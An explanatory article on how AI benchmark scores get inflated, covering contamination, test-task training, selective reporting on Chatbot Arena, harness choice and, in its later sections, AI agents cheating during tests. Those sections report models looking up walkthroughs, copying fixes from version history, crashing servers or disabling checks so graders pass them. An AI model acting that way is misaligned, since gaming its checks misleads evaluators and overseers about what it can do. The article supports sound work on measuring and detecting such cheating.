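# Gaming of Fixed AI Benchmarks and the Move to Open-Ended, Deployment-Like Evaluation

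## What a benchmark measures and what counts as gaming it

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers, companies and governments use to compare AI systems. Most well-known benchmarks are fixed, meaning that the tasks stay the same from one test to the next, whether they are public or secret. Fixed tasks make systems easy to compare, but they also give developers a definite target, and a developer or the AI system itself can raise the score without a matching gain in ability. Some evaluators have therefore turned to open-ended evaluation, where success is not fully defined in advance and someone has to judge it, and to deployment-like evaluation, where the tasks, tools and surroundings resemble those of real use. It is still unclear whether these designs are harder to game and whether anyone has the resources to check their results, and both questions depend on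 what counts as gaming.

### From items to a score

An item is a single task or question in a benchmark, and a grader is whatever decides whether an answer is correct. In GSM8K, each item is a grade-school maths word problem, and the grader is a program that compares the model's short answer with an answer key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used this kind of exact comparison at least in part, while 17.1% used another model as judge and 13.0% used human ratings. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares three kinds of grader. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it rejects valid answers that come in an unexpected form. A model can grade free-form work, but its verdicts vary and people have to calibrate them. Human experts give the most trusted judgements,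 but they are slow and cost the most.

Many newer benchmarks test agents, AI models that act through tools over many steps, for instance by editing files and running code. An agent needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and memory. As Anthropic points out, testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together.

If the grader marks each answer as correct or wrong, the score is the fraction of items the system answers correctly. The score is useful mainly as an estimate of how the system would do on other items the builder might have chosen. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions for this estimate to hold: the model must be independent of the test data, the items must be independent draws from a single population, and there must be enough of them.

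The first condition is a long-standing rule in machine learning: developers train a model on one part of the data and test it on another part that they kept out of training. This rule is hard to enforce for language models because they are trained on huge, barely filtered copies of the web. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt observes that evaluators no longer know, and cannot control, what data a model was trained on.

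### Why shared tests carry so much weight

Shared tests in AI began with a funding problem. DARPA, the US defence research agency, paid for much of the early work, and researchers promised it machine translation or object recognition within months or a few years but did not deliver. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the agency adopted the common task method in the late 1980s: it replaced the promises with concrete problems, made the data for building solutions public, and measured performance on data that the entrants had not seen. argmin's *Benchmarking Culture*, a blog post by a machine learning researcher, suggests that the whole field came to depend on such tests because nobody can formally prove that a program learned from examples will work on new ones. Researchers instead convince one another by evaluation, and shared data gives them a common basis for it.

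ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, became the standard example of a benchmark. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors by about 10% and set off the boom in deep learning. The reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and computer vision researchers took that drop as a measure of their field's progress.

The audience for benchmark results has since grown well beyond researchers, and a few points on a public test can now be worth a good deal of money. Hardt's essay describes chief executives who recite their company's result on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, to shareholders. It also describes how an underdog's success on reasoning benchmarks shook stock markets around the world.

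### Construct validity and Goodhart's law

People who quote a benchmark score usually mean that the system has a broader ability, such as reasoning or writing software. Psychologists call such an ability, which nobody can observe directly, a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. Bean and colleagues break the link between ability and score into parts. In GSM8K, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. The link can fail at any of these points. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that pupils sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good result on it would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) raises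 the broader question of whether solving olympiad problems captures all the components of reasoning, and only those.

Even ImageNet has weaknesses as a benchmark. Of its 1,000 classes, 120 are dog breeds. An answer counts as correct if any of its five guesses is the right label, even when the other four are unrelated to the picture. When researchers built a new test set using the original method, models did about 11 to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better at classifying images, but not claims about how often a model will err on images in general. They treat validity as a property of the inference drawn from a score, so the same score can support one inference and not another. Of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

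A test can lose its construct validity once people compete on it. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. According to Moresapien's reference entry *Goodhart's Law*, Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships in monetary policy broke down once policymakers relied on them. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

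Taken literally, the law is too strong. Researchers competed on ImageNet's public data for nearly a decade, and the rankings held up. One likely reason is that the entrants trained on the same data and so were equally prepared for the test. Developers of language models each choose their own training data, and Hardt warns that a worse model may then overtake a better one because it "crammed better for the test". In that case, even rankings, the one thing ImageNet measured dependably, become unreliable.

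### A definition, and an example with numbers

Gaming a benchmark means raising the score by means that do not raise, to the same degree, the ability its builders set out to measure. A company games a benchmark whether it trains on the test answers deliberately or because its web crawler collected them by accident. The accidental case deserves less blame, but the score is just as misleading to buyers. Ability has no percentage scale of its own, so a workable yardstick is the score that the same system would get on new items, with a grader that checks the task properly. Apart from luck, any amount by which the reported score exceeds that figure is due to gaming.

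Take a benchmark of 100 items and a model that can solve 60% of items it has never seen. Contamination has occurred: 20 of the items, with their answers, were in the training data, and the model has memorised them. It gets those 20 right and solves 60% of the other 80:

0.6 × 80 + 20 = 68

The model scores 68, but its ability is still 60. This assumes the memorised items are no easier or harder than the rest. The score could have been anywhere from 60, if the model had memorised only items it could already solve, to 80, if it had memorised only items it could not.

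Memorisation also helps weak models more than strong ones. With the same 20 memorised answers, a model that can solve 30% of unseen items scores 44, a gain of 14 points, while one that can solve 90% scores 92, a gain of two. Contamination therefore narrows the gaps between models' scores, and where it is uneven it can reverse their ranking. An uncontaminated model that can solve 65% of unseen items would rank below the contaminated one that scores 68.

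### What gaming is not

The simplest contrast to gaming is honest improvement, where a developer finds a better training method and scores rise on both the benchmark and fresh items. A better harness can also be honest improvement if customers get the same one. If the developer builds it only for the test, the score is for a product that nobody can use.

Random error can raise or lower a score. In the example, with only 100 items, the 95% confidence interval around the score of 68 runs from about 59 to 77. This includes the true value of 60, so the score alone gives no sign of a problem. With 10,000 items, of which the model has memorised 2,000, the interval narrows to about 67 to 69, and the true value lies far outside it. Adding items reduces random error but also makes a gamed score look more trustworthy. NIST, the US standards institute, has published a statistical method for estimating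 what it calls generalized accuracy, roughly the accuracy on the wider pool of questions behind a benchmark, and has tried it on 22 models. Such methods are badly needed, since only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, but they do not by themselves distinguish memorised answers from solved ones.

A benchmark result can be very uncertain even when nobody has gamed the benchmark. METR, a research group in Berkeley, estimates the longest task an AI model can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper bound.

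A badly built test gives wrong scores even when neither the developer nor the model is gaming it. Anthropic describes a task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer tasks, that required a script but didn't specify where to save it. The grader checked only one location, so agents could fail through no fault of their own. Defects can also exaggerate one model's advantage over another. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that seemed to outperform its predecessor on database queries. The newer model usually limited the number of rows it requested, which happened to avoid a fault in the harness. Once an engineer repaired the fault, much of the improvement disappeared. The fault had presumably lowered the older model's score, in which case the newer model's score was the more accurate of the two. Exploiting such a defect counts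 as gaming when a developer or a model does it to raise the model's score above its ability.

### Before the test and during it

Developers can game a benchmark before the test, mainly by training the model on the test items or on large amounts of material of the same type. The evidence is in the training data, which outsiders rarely see. A model can also game the benchmark during the test through what it does with its tools. Evidence of this is in the transcript, a record of everything the model read, wrote and did, which an evaluator who runs the test usually has.

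The most useful definition of gaming by the model comes from *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a late-2025 post by Hamin and Edelman on the research blog of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests AI models. The post defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what evaluators want a task to measure and how they implemented it, so that the model solves the task "in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". It distinguishes two kinds. In solution contamination, the model gets the answer during the test, for instance by searching the internet for a walkthrough. Calling this solution lookup avoids confusion with contaminated training data. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the grader without doing the task as intended. In one logged attempt, a model was supposed to break into a server through a specific vulnerability but instead crashed the server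 with a flood of traffic, and the grader counted that as a success.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a different definition. In its cybersecurity tests, a model cheats if it leaves the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The British and American definitions usually agree, but a model that breaks a rule and gains nothing by it has cheated under the British definition even though its score remains a fair measure. Using a loophole that is within the task's scope and that no rule forbids is cheating only under the American definition. The American definition is better for judging how far to trust a score, and it applies the definition of gaming to a model's conduct. The British one is easier to apply, since a reviewer can check a transcript against written rules without first settling what the test was supposed to measure.

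### A hard case

Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of newly written problems of the same type as those in a benchmark, none of which appear in the benchmark. The model gets much better at this type of problem and at nothing else. Has the developer gamed the benchmark?

Whether a gain counts as gaming, when judged by fresh items, depends on where those items come from. Suppose a benchmark consists of one type of geometry problem, and training raises a model's score from 60 to 80. The model would also score 80 on new problems of the same type, so if the builders claim only to measure skill at such problems, the gain is real. But suppose they claim to measure mathematical ability, such problems make up a tenth of mathematics, and the model solved 60% of problems of every type before training. On a fair sample of mathematics it now scores 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 60 = 62. Its mathematical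 ability has risen by two points while its benchmark score has risen by 20, so 18 of those points are gaming relative to the builders' claim.

Some researchers would apply the same standard whatever a score is claimed to show. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) favours a stricter version of the old rule on training and test data, in which no test item may be too similar to any training example, because a general-purpose model should be able to handle entirely new problems. By that standard, the geometry score supports neither claim. Guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, leans the same way. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) counts training on a benchmark's "contents or formats" as a contamination risk. Hardt proposes to even out the preparation by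 training every model on the same task-specific data before the test. This would show which model learns better, but a buyer gets the model as the developer ships it, without that extra training.

Too much counts as gaming under the strict rule. A company that needs a model to write database queries wants one that has practised on thousands of them, and needn't care whether its poetry improves. The fault in the geometry case is presenting a narrow gain as a broad one, and the broader the claim, the more of the gain is gaming. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) raised a separate objection to broad claims in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They argued that any benchmark is specific and finite, so it cannot represent "language understanding" or "visual understanding" as a whole. Builders who make such claims also make the hard case impossible to decide, because nobody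 can draw a fair sample from an ability without agreed limits, and such agreement is often missing. Of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues that define what they measure, 47.8% use a definition that other researchers contest.

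## How developers raise a score without raising the ability

A developer chooses its model's training data and usually also chooses which test results to publish. Contamination and training on the test task both inflate a score through the training data. Selective reporting can inflate a score even when nobody has prepared the model for the test.

### Contamination

Benchmark items spread across the web soon after publication. Benchmark creators post them so that others can run the test, researchers quote them in papers, and programmers share worked solutions. Crawlers that gather training text collect all of this. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had been trained on some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs.

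Developers who hold the training data can search it for benchmark items. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a paper on searching web-sized text collections, describes a common procedure. A program cuts each item into overlapping 50-character strings, one starting at each word, and looks up each string in the collection. It classes the item as clean if less than 20% of the strings turn up, suspicious from 20% and dirty from 80%. For question-answering benchmarks, the program searches only for the questions, because an answer may be a single number or letter. A dirty result therefore shows that the question was in the collection, but not whether the answer appeared beside it or whether a model remembered either.

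Exact matching also often misses reworded questions, as shown by earlier work that *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews. Careful developers therefore add looser comparisons. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check that compared 1,535 tasks for training agents with 3,251 items from 12 benchmark groups, including GSM8K and three versions of Terminal-Bench. The researchers combined exact matching with a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of whether two tasks had the same meaning. A check like this can find copied or reworded items, but it isn't meant to exclude training tasks that are merely of the same kind as the test.

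Outsiders usually can't search the training data, so they look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. One method is a twin test, a set of new items that match the old ones in style and difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) describes an early example, GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to GSM8K. The largest drop was eight points, for the small model Yi-6B-Chat, which solved 43.7% of the old problems and 35.7% of the new ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 75.2% to 69.0%. These models are long out of date, but a twin test still comes closest to measuring gaming directly.

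A twin test needs many items to be useful. The model in the earlier example scores 68 on a contaminated benchmark and would score 60 on new items. With 100 items in each set, that eight-point difference has a standard error of almost seven points, so it could easily be chance. It reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only when each set has about 275 items. The new items may also simply be harder, in which case all models should score lower, as they did on the remade ImageNet test. Uneven drops among models of similar strength are better evidence of contamination.

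Evaluators can avoid writing new items if they know when a model's training data ends. Problems that appeared after that date cannot have been in the data, so a model that does much better on older problems was probably trained on some of them. This works well for annual competitions such as AIME, if each year's exam is about as hard as the last. Each new model has to be tested on newer problems, because its training data will include last year's.

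Other methods reword items and test how the model responds. PaCoST, for example, pairs each item with a similar counterpart and compares the model's confidence in its two answers. According to *LastingBench* (2025), a model that is significantly more confident on the originals has probably seen them before.

Developers can defeat many of these detection methods, whether or not they intend to. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested ten methods on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In one experiment, the researchers trained a base model on benchmark items, and the detectors picked up the contamination. Further training on clean problems then concealed it. In another, they took a model that could already reason well and trained it on benchmark items with worked reasoning. Its scores rose steeply, but almost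 all the detectors did little better than guessing.

A clean result from such a detector is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model is uncontaminated. Twin tests are less affected by this problem because they measure score inflation directly rather than traces of memory. They can still miss training that raises scores on both the old items and their twins.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) named this practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, and they don't regard it as misconduct. Some developers mix question-and-answer material into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Others try different mixtures of training data and keep the one that produces the best benchmark scores.

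Developers can systematically select training data that resembles a benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark items. Comparing every document on the web with every item is impractical, so the researchers rank a sample and train a small classifier to recognise the top 10%. The classifier then scores the whole collection, and by default they keep the best-scoring 10% of the text. This can work without any benchmark item entering the training data, so a search for copied text may find nothing.

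To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt tested 56 models on MMLU and GSM8K. They split the models at November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention such preparation at about that time. Newer models might do better simply because they used more computing power, so the researchers fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is the model's accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy stays at the level of guessing below the threshold c, then rises with the logarithm of computing power at the rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. That lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

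The researchers then gave every model the same fine-tuning, which is additional training on a narrower set of data. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 examples of mathematical reasoning for GSM8K. Afterward, the newer models' lead was small and no longer statistically significant. The older models had gained far more than the newer ones, and some that had scored at the level of guessing rose by more than ten points.

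Two further experiments make it less likely that so much fine-tuning blurred real differences between models. In the first, the researchers used only older models and fine-tuned a copy of each. The copies outscored the originals by about as much as newer models had outscored older ones, and the gap disappeared once both groups received the same preparation.

The second experiment used two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, on which newer models had no apparent advantage. In their usual format, the evaluator checks which answer text the model assigns the highest probability. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice in the style of MMLU, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. If the newer models had memorised the questions, they should have scored higher in the original format too. They had more likely learned to handle multiple-choice questions.

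How much of this counts as gaming depends on what the scores are taken to show. A model may know an answer but fail to pick the right letter, so some of the older models' MMLU scores were probably too low, and the newer models' scores were not necessarily too high. Practice with word problems presumably teaches a model to solve them, so part of the 19-point lead may reflect skill that is useful to users. But the lead was poor evidence that developers had found better ways to turn computing power into general ability. The result covers only models with at most 70 billion parameters that were available by mid-2024, so it doesn't show how much of later progress has the same cause.

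Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that equal preparation has practical limits as a remedy. The evaluator has to pay for the fine-tuning, and for many tasks suitable data is expensive or doesn't exist. If one developer trained on proprietary data, nobody else can match that preparation. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for a training set by using reinforcement learning at test time. The method brought model rankings on GSM8K and another maths benchmark, MathQA, closer together, much as ordinary fine-tuning had done. Evaluators must still be able to train the model, but with many commercial models they can only send questions and read the answers.

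### When the benchmark is also a training ground

Reinforcement learning has made preparing models for the test task much more common. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers therefore need many tasks with automatic graders, which is what a benchmark for agents consists of.

*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, gives the example of Harbor, a leading platform for running agent benchmarks. Harbor is also used for reinforcement learning, so models could train directly on data from many of the benchmarks it hosts. Even if a developer doesn't train on the test items, the training tasks may be very similar to them. Kapoor and his colleagues think this problem is built into benchmarking, since a task precise enough to grade automatically is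 also precise enough to train on.

The overlap shows that high scores on such tests may come from narrow practice, but not how often they do. A model trained on thousands of command-line tasks may well become good at command-line work in general. To find out whether it has, evaluators would need tasks that differ from the training tasks in more than wording, but they rarely know what the training tasks were.

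### Do rankings survive?

The strongest defence of benchmarks is that they can rank models correctly even though their scores are unreliable. Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers behind the 56-model experiment, has argued along these lines. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes his description of benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning". He argues that a benchmark's main contribution to science is a valid ranking.

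Image recognition offers strong evidence that model rankings carry over to new data. Models kept their order on ImageNet's remade test set, and *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a more demanding replication by Hardt's group. The group built a dataset called ImageNot that matched ImageNet only in its size and number of classes. People had carefully curated ImageNet's pictures, while the group took ImageNot's from an unfiltered web crawl and selected them only by the text of their captions. Well-known model designs ranked the same on both datasets, and each model's relative improvement over its predecessors was also the same. Wrong labels also harm a ranking less than one would expect. The group proved that, when annotators are unreliable, the best policy for a benchmark is to collect a single label for each picture.

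Language models don't show the same stability when evaluators test them as they are. *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.52, so, leaving ties aside, two benchmarks put 24% of the pairs in opposite orders on average. Tau was only slightly higher, at 0.55, for the two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA.

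After the researchers fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training set, the average tau rose to 0.76, meaning that two benchmarks disagreed on the order of only 12% of pairs of models. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and tau for the maths pair reached 0.84. A single factor now accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. Much of the earlier difference in scores between models seems to have come from how well they had been trained for the benchmarks rather than from their ability.

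Hardt's defence thus applies to language models only if they are equally prepared. Equal preparation ranks models by their potential, so Zhang and colleagues still recommend ordinary testing for anyone who will use a model as released. They also had to leave out models with more than 14 billion parameters and benchmarks with fewer than 1,000 training examples, and most of the 24 benchmarks they used are multiple choice. It is unknown whether equal preparation would make rankings consistent for the largest models or for agent benchmarks.

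### Publishing the best of several results

A developer can also leave the training data alone and take advantage of chance. Suppose it has ten versions of a model, each able to solve 80% of problems of a certain kind, and tests them on a benchmark of 500 items. Chance gives each score a standard error of 1.8 percentage points:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018

If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten scores will on average lie 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

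1.54 × 1.8 = 2.8

The developer can therefore expect to publish a score of 82.8 for a model whose ability is 80. The expected gain is 1.0 point with two versions and 3.6 points with 27, so the first few extra versions add the most.

In practice the errors are correlated, because versions of one model tend to fail on the same items. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation for five versions of a small Qwen model on MMLU and GSM8K. With all the items pooled, the correlation was 0.90, which would reduce a gain of 2.8 points to 0.9. But the leaderboard they studied gives each benchmark equal weight in its average. GSM8K has only 1,319 items against MMLU's 14,042, so most of the random error in the average comes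 from GSM8K, where the versions' errors were less correlated. For the average score the correlation was 0.46, which would reduce the gain to 2.0 points.

Outsiders know neither the correlation nor the number of versions, so Yang and Chen calculate, for each assumed correlation, how many hidden versions a developer could have tested before a published lead lost statistical support. They applied the method to 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that one model is better than the next one down. Of these, 391 lacked support even if the developer had tested only one version. The third-place model's lead over the fourth had support if the developer had tested one version, but not if it had tested three or more. On this leaderboard, then, ordinary chance undermined far more claims than selection could. This also limits Hardt's defence, because a benchmark may reliably separate strong models from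 weak ones and still provide almost no evidence about which of two adjacent models is better.

### Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model uses the votes to score each AI model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. The site's operator, called LMArena in 2025, is now called Arena.

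Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some developers had tested many versions in private and published only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta then released one model, which appeared in second place, according to the paper's conference abstract.

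To see how much private testing could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

Arena rejected much of the criticism. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere. It also said that the two identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals. That is true, but it doesn't answer the charge, because a developer who publishes the better of two scores benefits from this kind of random difference. The software developer Simon Willison similarly complained that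 Arena's first response did not address the freedom to publish only the best of dozens of scores.

Arena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers chose to put into the simulation. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point lead would win roughly 51.6% of contests, though that lead can still move it up several places where scores are close.

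The gain also fades, because new visitors keep voting after a model's release. Fixed benchmarks lack this protection, because a developer that reruns its winning version on the same 500 items is still testing it on all the items that happened to suit it.

LMArena (2025) said in its September leaderboard policy that it would mark the score of any model it had tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrived. Developers may still test several versions, and the ones they withdraw get no public score. Singh and colleagues' main recommendation had been to publish every result.

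Collecting fresh votes does not stop a developer from raising its score by choosing a version that suits the voters. Meta's second-place entry was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version gave longer and more engaging answers than the public one and used many emojis, which the public one did not. Meta had labelled the entry experimental, but the leaderboard's operators said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the company should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please human voters. The high score may have been accurate for the experimental version, but people took it for the score of the public one.

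Meta's outgoing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him explaining that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If one version of a model scores 80 in maths and 60 in programming, and another scores 60 and 80, a developer can advertise 80 in both by reporting the better result for each subject, although neither version scores 80 in both.

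Private testing gives developers data as well as scores. Singh and colleagues found that increasing the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data brought only limited benefits on other tasks, so most of that gain would count as gaming for anyone who reads the leaderboard as a measure of general quality. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a model, so it cannot show what would happen with human voters. The objection is fair for the exact figures, but Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results correlate closely with the Arena's.

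### The choice of harness

A model's score can also depend on its harness, the software around it. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* summarises a comparison of harnesses on SWE-bench Verified by the research organisation Epoch AI. Changing only the harness moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. These differences are much larger than the 2.8 points from picking the best of ten versions.

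Even on simple question-and-answer tests, scores depend on how the test is run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one model's score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the test software's settings. The company that hosts a model can matter more. GLM-4.6, an openly available model, scored around 80% on the same benchmark through some hosts and below 40% through others because of faults such as cut-off answers.

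The apparent lack of a neutral harness makes gaming harder to spot. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, combined four general-purpose harnesses with several models on six benchmarks and collected 52,168 runs. OpenCode performed best on average, but the ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark. An evaluator who uses the same harness for every model therefore puts some models at a disadvantage, and a developer who switches to a harness that suits its own model may only be removing that disadvantage.

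An extreme example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles that humans can solve completely. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two results for the model on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% with a second harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context during a long task.

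Both figures are correct. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models from different companies, since all of them are tested with the same harness. The 99.9% measures the model with OpenAI's own tools, and reporting it is fair as long as customers get those tools too. OpenAI would be gaming the benchmark if it compared that figure with a rival's score from the standard harness and attributed the difference to the models themselves.

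## How models cheat during a test

A model taking a multiple-choice test can only pick an answer, but an agent can search files, run code and often use the internet. It can use any of these tools to find the answer or interfere with the grader. NIST's *Background* page on cheating explains that running code is so flexible that it allows many approaches the evaluator never intended.

Reinforcement learning can make cheating more likely by teaching a model to exploit loopholes in its training tasks. Developers call this reward hacking and try to catch it, but a released model may still have learned to do it. Such cheating needn't involve intent to deceive. Programmers often look up published solutions, and an agent that does so during a test may be doing what its users normally want.

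### Solution lookup

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found clear cases of models looking up solutions to Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from past competitions. In each challenge, the competitor has to extract a secret string, called a flag, from a vulnerable system or from files. Competitors and organisers later posted walkthroughs of many challenges online. In one transcript, OpenAI's GPT-5 downloaded walkthroughs, searched them for text formatted like a flag and submitted what it found.

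Programmers have already fixed the bugs that models are given to fix in SWE-bench Verified, so the corrected code is online. OpenAI's o3 looked it up in two of 498 tasks when tested by CAISI, which had left internet access on so that agents could install the software they needed.

Turning off the internet doesn't prevent cheating if the answer is already in the test environment. CAISI discovered that agents had found one Cybench flag in a configuration file that should not have contained it. In software tasks, a project's version history can include the later fix. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from that history. Counting those answers as failures would lower its score to about 61%.

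### Grader gaming

In one SWE-bench task, a program's internal check failed whenever some of its data overlapped. OpenAI's o4-mini should have removed the overlap but instead switched off the check, and the grader accepted the result. On CVE-Bench, another test in CAISI's audit, a model crashed a server instead of exploiting its vulnerability. Five models bypassed the intended vulnerability on CVE-Bench, and several of them found loopholes in the same tasks, which suggests a problem with those tasks rather than with one model.

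Wang and colleagues reviewed past incidents and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes. Three come from not separating the agent from the grader: they share an environment, the grader runs code that the agent wrote, or the grader relies on test results that the agent could have altered. Three more are flaws in grading: the grader checks only for certain words, gives full credit for something easier than the real task, or, if it is a model, follows instructions hidden in the answer. The last two are answers left within the agent's reach and permissions that the agent doesn't need. Some flaws are harmless alone but not in combination. For example, internet access doesn't help an agent cheat if nothing useful is online, but it can be enough if the answer has been published.

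### Answers supplied by the harness

A model can also receive the answer without looking for it. Developers who supply their own harness when they enter a model on a leaderboard can put answers into the instructions or files that the harness passes to the model. Meerkat, a system for searching large collections of transcripts, found developers who had hidden correct answers in this way. In these cases the model does nothing wrong, because it only uses the material it was given.

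Terminal-Bench's operators give a run a score of zero if the model exploited a loophole, but they remove the whole submission if the entrant cheated. They now also require a transcript of every successful run.

### Four audits

CAISI used a language model to search transcripts from its past tests, and people then checked every successful case it flagged. Hamin and Edelman report that cheating produced the solution in 0.3% of Cybench runs and in 4.8% of runs on an internal version of CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, solution lookup succeeded in 0.1% of runs and grader gaming in 0.2%. These rates are lower bounds, since the search may have missed cases, and they are averages across models. All five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from o4-mini, one of the five models tested, which successfully cheated this way on 1% of the tasks.

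Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked for flag guessing tried to guess Cybench flags without solving the challenge, and some did so in most of their runs, but no guess was right. Failed attempts are evidence about a model's behaviour, but they don't raise its score.

The Meerkat audit, published in April 2026, found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%) and implicated four models, according to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026).

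Kouremetis and his colleagues at Dreadnode, a security company, found a much higher figure in their own trial. They ran 22 models from seven developers on 23 Cybench challenges of medium difficulty, once under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. Every agent had a web search tool. A model reviewed each transcript, and a program scanned it for suspicious patterns. When the two disagreed, the model reconsidered, and a person settled any remaining disagreements.

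In the baseline condition, the instructions did not mention cheating. The models passed 210 of 506 runs, or 41.5%. The reviewers found signs of cheating in 78 of those passes, or 37.1%. Counting only the other 132 passes lowers the pass rate to 26.1%. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was the only model that showed no sign of cheating, and it passed no challenges.

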